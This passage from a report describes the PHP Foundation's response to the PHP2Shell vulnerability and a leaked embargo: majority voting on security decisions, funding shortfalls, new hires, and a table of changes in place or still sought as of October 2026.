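The security team was still moving to majority decisions on 21 October, according to the PHP Foundation. This change was the main response to the delay of 2024. A vote would prevent one objection from blocking a repair indefinitely, but it works well only if enough voters understand the engine. The October changelog credits five developers with the PHP2Shell repair: the three whom Dusch praised, Nicolas Grekas, and a developer known as ndossche. With a group that small, losing one or two people could slow the next repair under any voting rule.

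Keeping those people depends on money. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation received $730,534 from sponsors and individuals in 2025 and had 11 contracted developers at year's end. It spent roughly $870,000, about $139,000 more than it received in donations. The Foundation described itself as solvent, with healthy reserves, but it cannot run a deficit every year, and it has since taken on more security work. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) describes the Foundation as seeking sustained funding, and both Dusch and Daubois used their public accounts to ask companies for sponsorship.

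The table separates the changes already in place from those that PHP had only begun or was still seeking in October.

| Change | Status in October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem Security Team | In place since May | The PHP Foundation |
| Daubois hired to help with reports | In place since July | The PHP Foundation |
| Scherzer hired for hardening | In place since September | The PHP Foundation |
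| Daybreak Red used to check reports | In place | Daubois |
| Security decisions by majority | Begun, not finished | The PHP Foundation |
| Clearing the backlog of reports | Continuing | Daubois |
| Sustained funding | Sought | EconoTimes |

None of these changes deals with how PHP shares patches before a release, which is where the embargo failed. Dusch criticised Chainguard two days after the release, but Barnes's account of the interview mentions neither a penalty for the company nor a new rule about who receives patches early. The Foundation called Calif's video a mistake and, in the same statement, credited the firm's research with helping to make the full danger clear.
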